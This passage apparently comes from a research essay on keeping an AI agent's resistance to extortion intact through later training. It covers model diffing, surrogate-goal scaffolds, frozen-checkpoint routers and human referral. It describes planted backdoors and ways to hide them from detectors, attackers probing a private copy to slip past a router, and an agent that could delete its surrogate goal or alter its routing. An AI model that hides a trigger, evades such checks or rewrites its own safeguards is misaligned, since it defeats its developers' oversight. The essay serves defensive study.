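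A developer can measure how often the search finds the kind of loss they are worried about by making copies of the model, deliberately weakening their resistance to various threats, and running the search on each copy. If the search finds the weakness in all of 59 independently prepared copies, then by the rule of three its miss rate is about 5% or less, with 95% confidence. That figure applies to weaknesses like the ones the developer introduced, but a loss that arises as a side effect of training on code may take a different form.

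### Comparing what happens inside the model

A change can be visible inside a model before any probe brings it out. In the two-weight example, after replay had reversed the response to a threat, subtracting the old weights from the new ones would have shown a change of −2 in the weight for threatening language, without anyone having to write a threat.

The activations can also reveal a disposition that is weakening but still holds. Suppose a model refuses a threat whenever its internal signal for refusing exceeds its signal for conceding. If later training lowers the refusing signal from 10 to 4 and raises the conceding signal from 2 to 3, the model still refuses every threat in the test set, but its margin has fallen from 8 to 1.

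A language model has billions of weights, and capability training changes most of them, so the developer needs a way to interpret the differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this by comparing activations in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. They translated that average into words and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate the change. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the results included words like "culinary" and text about cakes.

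An agent with access to these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

However, each of the trained models had learned one narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Capability training is usually closer to these mixed or broad cases than to narrow training. Even a clear trace would probably show only that the developer had trained the model on code, which the developer already knows, and not that the model had begun to pay extortionists.

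Anti-forgetting techniques can make the problem worse. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, in a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music.

They compared several ways of finding such behaviour, including Minder and colleagues' method and *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses differences in the two models' next-word scores. Both methods use ordinary text, and both worked much less well once the training included a penalty for moving away from the original model on ordinary prompts. This penalty closely resembles the KL penalties developers use to limit forgetting. A developer who uses one may therefore remove the evidence these methods depend on, while leaving a change that appears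 only under threat.

Comparing the weights directly was more reliable in these experiments, as the two-weight example suggests. The best version ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But Petrowitsch and colleagues could also hide backdoors from it, for example by reordering a network's internal units without changing what the network computes. They also had to choose the relevant words in advance to score the results. That is easy with a word like "whale", but a weaker tendency to refuse threats may not correspond to any particular word.

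A difference between two checkpoints may also have no effect on behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on prompts that contained the backdoor triggers but had normal answers. When they searched the weights for the trigger, they found it as readily in the controls as in the backdoored models. The search could detect that a model had learned to recognise the trigger, but not whether the trigger made it do anything harmful. OpenAI similarly warns that the internal features that change most may not be the ones that cause a behaviour.

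Researchers have also trained crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two models and identify those that only one of them uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents the method as a first step whose findings need checking by other means. A developer could follow up on a feature that only one checkpoint uses by writing threat scenarios that activate it and testing both checkpoints on them.

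An unchanged feature also doesn't guarantee the same action, because later layers may use it differently. In the two-weight example, both checkpoints represent a threat by the same number, x₂, but one resists the threat and the other gives in. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models likewise kept their internal refusal signal but still complied. So a developer who finds that the new checkpoint still recognises threats can't conclude that it still resists them.

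### Installing the disposition last

A developer can avoid the question of whether a disposition survives capability training by finishing that training first, then installing the disposition or renewing an earlier version of it. If no more training follows, nothing can weaken the disposition before the model's release.

*AuditBench* suggests that a short, late training stage can install a behaviour in a large model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their models on 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour and the rest were ordinary chats. They made one pass through this data and trained only a low-rank adapter. Each of the 56 models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Guo and colleagues similarly found that a few safety examples restored lost refusals. Neither experiment concerned threats or commitments, and nobody appears to have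 published a test of installing a strategic disposition in a late training stage.

The new risk is that the last stage damages the capabilities. Once replay has left the two-weight model at (1, −1), training on the pure threat (0, 1) with target +1 raises the second weight until the weights are back at (1, 1). The model resists threats again, but it has lost everything it learned in capability training.

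Adding the third weight from the earlier repair and replaying the capability data prevents this. Protecting capabilities is a better use of replay than protecting the disposition, because developers have plenty of coding and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. If the last stage damages those abilities, ordinary benchmarks are likely to show it.

But the repaired model still gives way to the stronger threat that no training example covered. After renewal, the developer no longer has to ask whether the disposition survived, but still has to ask whether it generalises. OpenAI writes that models can fail to carry trained values over to new situations, and that models trained today need to cope with many other AI systems. The developer still needs a varied set of threats in the last stage, and should hold out whole kinds of threat for testing.

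Renewal also produces a new checkpoint, so earlier tests and deployment records no longer apply to it directly. Developers rarely stop training a successful model, and they would have to renew the disposition and test it again after each update.

### A claim with stated limits

In aviation and other safety-critical industries, developers often have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a longer-term aim.

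A developer can apply the same idea to one strategic disposition by limiting the claim to situations it has defined. Suppose it has trained an approved model, checkpoint A, further on code to produce checkpoint B. If the tests and the search found no disagreements, it could write:

> We compared checkpoints A and B on four kinds of English-language scenario: extortion by email with demands of up to $50,000, final offers from suppliers who say they cannot change them, price negotiations with a disclosed copy of the model, and threats that interrupt a coding task. Our scenario generator drew 4,400 independent examples of each kind, and the checkpoints' most probable decisions agreed in every example. We are 95% confident that they differ in fewer than 0.1% of the scenarios of each kind that the generator produces. Our automated search also found no disagreement within these four kinds. The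 same search found the weakness in all 59 models whose resistance to such threats we had deliberately weakened. We have not tested larger demands, other languages, other kinds of threat, or opponents who hold the model's weights or adapt their wording to it. We make no claim about these, or about situations that the model could distinguish from our tests. This statement no longer applies if anyone trains checkpoint B further.

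The sample is larger than the 3,000 examples required by the rule of three for a limit of 0.1% because the developer is making four claims at once. To be 95% confident that all four hold, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each, which takes about 4,400 clean examples. The calculation also assumes that the developer scores the decisions correctly.

The statement is about change, so it is reassuring only if checkpoint A already resisted these threats. The developer should report A's concession rate alongside the statement. If the disposition was renewed after the last capability training, the developer could drop the comparison and report how often the final model concedes.

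A company could reasonably use this claim to decide whether checkpoint B can replace A in the four kinds of situation, if real cases resemble the generated ones. The claim would not justify advertising that the model resists extortion. If the checkpoints differ in just under 0.1% of the email scenarios, and B concedes in each of those, an extortionist with a private copy of B who tries 3,000 messages from the same generator has about a 95% chance of finding one that works.

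## Can the disposition be kept where later training does not reach?

Capability training changes a language model's weights, but not the ordinary software in an agent built around the model. That software controls what text the model receives and which of its answers take effect. A developer could implement part of a strategic disposition in this software, or have an older checkpoint, a person or a fixed rule make the most important decisions. The most direct experiments with this idea so far concern surrogate goals.

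### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success.

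| Alice's threat | If the agent gives in | If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on hostile advertisements | Bob leaves the market | Alice loses $100 and Bob's business suffers |
| Burn $100 | Bob leaves the market | Alice loses $100 and Bob is unharmed |

The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that fail, but the agent gives in as often as before. A developer could instead train the agent to refuse all threats. Baumann, who named the idea of surrogate goals in the 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, warns that threateners might punish such an agent to discourage others from adopting the same policy, which would harm what the agent originally cared about. A surrogate goal leaves threateners no worse off, so they have no such reason to punish an agent for having one.

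The goal must also not interfere with the agent's ordinary work. Baumann's example is an aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across, which almost never exist unless somebody makes one to carry out a threat. He also suggests a dormant version that takes effect only when somebody threatens the agent, but this requires a reliable way to tell threats from honest trade.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer formally analysed surrogate goals, a kind of safe Pareto improvement, in games with a short list of possible moves. But language models have to recognise the same kind of situation in free text.

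### Three ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make models respond to threats of burning money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. They compared three main methods:

- With simple prompting, the model reads an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples that show how to tell the different kinds of threat apart.
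- With fine-tuning, the researchers collect answers to ordinary threats and train the model to give the same answers when the threatener proposes to burn money.
- With a three-step scaffold, software calls the model up to three times, each time in a fresh context. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second call translates it into the ordinary threat that the sender would otherwise have made. A final call answers the translation.

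The final call uses a fresh context, so the model sees only an ordinary threat and no mention of surrogate goals. This matters because a model whose context shows that a threat is harmless to its user may be less likely to give in.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn as much money as spreading them would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each version to estimate how often the model gave in.

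Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement, since they would refuse both kinds of threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. To get suitable starting behaviour, the researchers wrote a long prompt that told the models which threats to take seriously, so their results describe models under that prompt.

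To look for side effects, they wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could protect money from a fire unrelated to coercion, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash.

| Method | Match with the intended response to surrogate threats | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | much worse than the other two | just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
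| Fine-tuning | best | about 9% |
| Three-step scaffold | close second | about 1–5%, depending on the model |

The percentages in the last column are square roots of the average squared change, so they don't show how the changes were distributed. A figure of 5% could come from slight changes in all 1,216 scenarios or from a complete reversal in 3 of them.

Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on responses to ordinary threats or on scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these benchmarks, apparently because it refused more questions. Fine-tuning worked better when the model learned from its own answers than from GPT-4's, consistent with the earlier evidence for on-policy training.

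The models are old, and the researchers fine-tuned only one of them, GPT-3.5, in April 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from about the same period. With GPT-3.5, the scaffold produced valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to do the translation. The researchers also did not train any model further after giving it the surrogate goal, so they did not test whether the goal would survive capability training.

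### What the scaffold keeps by construction

Fine-tuning searches for weights that make the model as likely to give in to the threat to burn money as to the threat to run advertisements. Later training changes the weights, and nothing in it keeps the two probabilities equal.

If the scaffold detects and translates perfectly, it turns *s* into *d* before the model decides. The agent then gives in to each threat with probability *c*(*d*), whatever the weights are. Capability training can still change that probability, for example by raising it from 10% to 40%. Bob will then lose the market more often, but Alice will still have no reason to prefer the advertisements.

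Some kinds of later training would make the two rates diverge in a fine-tuned agent. Suppose the developer trains the agent by reinforcement learning on simulated negotiations, rewarding it for how well Bob does. Bob loses nothing when Alice only burns money, so the agent learns to refuse those threats while still giving in to some of the others. Alice then goes back to the advertisements. If the scaffold is in place during training, the model sees only translated threats and cannot learn to treat the two kinds differently. But it is still rewarded for refusing translated threats, so it will probably start to refuse both kinds more often.

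The guarantee holds only when the first two steps both work. If the model detects 95% of surrogate threats and translates 95% of those correctly, the scaffold handles 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of them as intended. Suppose the agent gives in to ordinary threats 40% of the time and refuses whenever the scaffold fails. It then gives in to surrogate threats only 36% of the time. For a threatener who gains 10 from a concession and loses 3 by carrying out a threat, as in the earlier deterrence example, the ordinary threat is worth 2.2 and the surrogate threat about 1.7, so she will choose the ordinary one.

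The developer can compensate by making surrogate threats cheaper to carry out. In this example, the agent would have to treat a threat to burn about $74 as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. DiGiovanni describes the general remedy as a ratio between the costs of the two threats that offsets the threatener's risk that the agent ignores the surrogate.

The drawback of the discount is that it makes threatening the agent more attractive overall. Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that the threatener's private information creates the same trade-off. For example, Alice may own an advertising agency that can run a $100 campaign for $60. Bob doesn't know this, so he can't tell how large a discount would persuade her to burn money instead.

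Detection also has to work in untested situations. The narrow surrogate goal helps because the detection prompt can ask specifically whether a message contains a coercive threat, whether the threat involves literally burning banknotes, and whether the banknotes belong to the threatener. Alice also has a reason to make such a threat easy to recognise, since it works only if the agent notices it. Translation gives her more room for abuse than detection does. She might word a threat to burn $10 so that the model translates it into a threat to burn down Bob's shop, and so gain a concession that she could not get with any threat she could really carry out.

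Later training can damage both detection and translation. If it makes the model more reluctant to write threatening text, the model may refuse to translate, as GPT-3.5 often did. The developer could prevent this damage by using a frozen checkpoint for both steps and the newest checkpoint for the final answer. The software can also catch an outright refusal and pass the message to a person, but a missed detection produces no signal for it to catch.

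### Objections to surrogate goals

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that the agent cares about it. People often infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and Baumann notes that this puts credibility in conflict with efficiency. If the agent spends no effort on its surrogate goal, observers have no evidence that it has one. Campaigning against the burning of banknotes would be more convincing, but it would spend Bob's money on something he doesn't care about.

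Baumann replies that developers may be able to build advanced AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, or that a threatener may be able to simulate the agent and see how it responds. He adds that if Alice remains unconvinced, she will make the threat she would have made anyway, which leaves Bob no worse off. The scaffold makes the problem somewhat easier, because Bob can publish its code. Alice still needs proof that his agent runs that code, and she has to check the translation again whenever he changes the model that performs it.

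Even if Alice believes in the surrogate goal, she may threaten both to run the advertisements and to burn money, to put as much pressure on Bob as possible. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that she can raise the stakes by burning more money instead of adding the original threat. If the two threats are exactly equivalent, she also has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her a reason, Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this also changes how the agent treats a threatener who has never heard of its surrogate goal.

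According to Baumann, Yudkowsky considered a similar idea and argued that it fails because the modified agent would not want to keep its new goal. Once the agent truly cares about preventing platinum spheres, a threat to make them is a threat to something it values, so it has a reason to add another surrogate goal for protection or to delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its modified goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to build such a commitment. With the scaffold, the goal exists only in how the software routes messages. The model that answers the translated threat has no surrogate goal to delete, although a model with access to the software could still alter the routing.

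The order of decisions also matters. As with renegotiation, Bob may want to make tougher demands once failed threats harm him less, and Alice has less reason to cooperate if she expects this. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts one before setting its own demands, because the agent itself cares whether Alice burns the money. Repeated training makes this order hard to maintain, because a developer who retrains the agent's bargaining behaviour after installing the goal is setting its demands again, and the developer doesn't care about burned money.

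Real conflicts also offer more options than giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Bob might normally answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones of his own. He has no obvious equivalent when Alice burns money, so it isn't clear what the agent should do to treat both threats alike.

### Consulting a frozen checkpoint

A developer could also keep the old checkpoint and let it make the decisions that depend on the disposition. The newest model would do the ordinary work, and a router (software or a small model that sorts incoming messages) would send threats, commitments and dealings with copies to the old checkpoint. Later training does not change the old checkpoint's weights, so its response to any given input stays the same, and earlier test results remain valid for the inputs they covered.

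As with the scaffold, much depends on how well the router detects threats. Suppose the old checkpoint always refuses threats, the new one always gives in, and the router recognises 95% of threats. The agent would then give in to 5% of threats, which would be low enough to deter the threatener in the earlier example if she sent typical messages. But if she can experiment with a private copy of the system, she can look for a message that the router misses, and that message will work every time.

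The old checkpoint may also receive inputs unlike those in its tests. By the time the router detects a threat, the new model may have been negotiating for hours, and its summary of the conversation could omit a crucial detail. A developer can reduce this problem by passing on the opponent's own words in the same format as the tests. The old checkpoint's weaker abilities are harder to make up for. A model from two years earlier may lack knowledge of the software it has to protect, or may be deceived by a bluff that the new model would recognize.

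The new model can still give in to an extortionist in ways the router does not detect, for example by offering a large discount. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the system block payments, discounts and the release of data unless the old checkpoint approves them. Keeping the same checkpoint in service for years also gives attackers more time to study it, and a stolen copy would remain an exact guide to its decisions.

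If two instances of an agent both route a prisoner's dilemma to the same frozen checkpoint, its disposition to cooperate with copies still applies, because identical models make both decisions. But if the opponent runs the newest model without a router, the frozen checkpoint may be told that it faces a copy when it actually faces a descendant that has learned to defect.

### Referring decisions to people

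Human judgment doesn't change when a developer trains the model, and a person can ask questions that no test writer thought of. But the few cases that need a person's review are hard to find. In the earlier example, one interaction in ten million was a serious threat. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary interactions, it will send reviewers about 100,000 false alarms for every serious threat. Reading them at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the reviewers would soon start approving cases without reading them carefully.

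A developer can avoid the detection problem by having the software refer decisions based on what the agent is about to do. For example, it could require a person's approval for every payment above $10,000, whether or not anyone has noticed a threat. This rule works even against kinds of extortion nobody has imagined, as long as the extortionist wants a large payment. It doesn't stop an extortionist who asks for a hundred payments of $9,000, or who wants the company to abandon a market.

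Referral also replaces the model's disposition with a person's. An extortionist who learns that a manager makes the final decision can threaten the manager, who may be more willing to pay than the model was. The extortionist can also set a two-minute deadline, so the developer must decide what the agent does if nobody answers. A well-informed extortionist will then exploit that fallback policy. DiGiovanni's example of a war that leaves no human to ask is an extreme case of the same problem.

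### Instructions fixed in advance

The developer can write the fallback into the software as a fixed rule, such as a ban on paying anyone who has threatened the company. Capability training can't weaken the rule, and an opponent who can inspect the code has good reason to believe the software will follow it. But the rule has to apply to the right cases, and a rigid commitment can conflict with an equally rigid one on the other side.

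Game theorists have studied agreements that would make such collisions less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the renegotiation described earlier into programs that act for the players. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players sign a binding contract before they play. The players then make symbolic choices, and the contract determines the real outcome.

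The main example is a version of Chicken, in which each player does best by daring while the other swerves. The second player can also make a concession that lowers her payoff and that she would never choose on her own.

| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first player dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second player dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
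| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player dares, the contract makes the second concede, for payoffs of 8 and 0, and then makes the first pay the second 3. If both dare, the contract makes them actually collide with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

The contract changes each payoff to half the original plus 2.5, which leaves each player's preferences among the choices unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that players will make the same choices in both games. Every outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither, so both should sign even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

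Later training can't change the payoffs set by the contract, but it could still change how often the models dare. A language model might also choose differently in the two games, since small changes in wording affected how often some of the models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cooperated. A model that treats the contract as permission to dare more often could lose part of the benefit. Both sides must also agree to the contract in advance and have some way to enforce it, which is more realistic for two companies than for a company and an anonymous extortionist.

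### Agents that hand over when they are unsure

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that calculates for itself when to hand over control. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that a very bad reward, −*L*, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar actions are safe but still believes that new ones might lead to −*L*. Whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action.

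A large *L* makes the agent very cautious. Suppose its best plan brings an average reward of 0.9 if all goes well and −*L* forever if it doesn't. If *L* is 1,000, a 0.19% chance of disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

The agent also hands over to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them. The chance of a random handover is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, and each one lasts several steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that if a simple enough program can recognise some kind of event, the agent will never cause it when acting on its own unless a mentor has already caused it.

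This guarantee is attractive for rare decisions because it holds while the agent keeps learning. If a simple program could recognise payments to extortionists, the agent would never make the first one by itself. The mentor only needs to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be a person or a trusted AI policy, so a frozen checkpoint could be the mentor. But once any mentor has paid an extortionist, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing the same.

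In its ideal form, the agent could not run on any computer, and the vast collection of possible worlds it weighs must include the real one. A language model would estimate its own chance of disaster with weights that capability training changes, so a developer would need to keep that estimate in a separate, frozen model. The theorem also gives little protection against events that only a complex program can recognise, which are not "simple" in its sense. A person can describe paying an extortionist in a few words, but a program that recognises extortion in free text may have to be about as complex as a language model.
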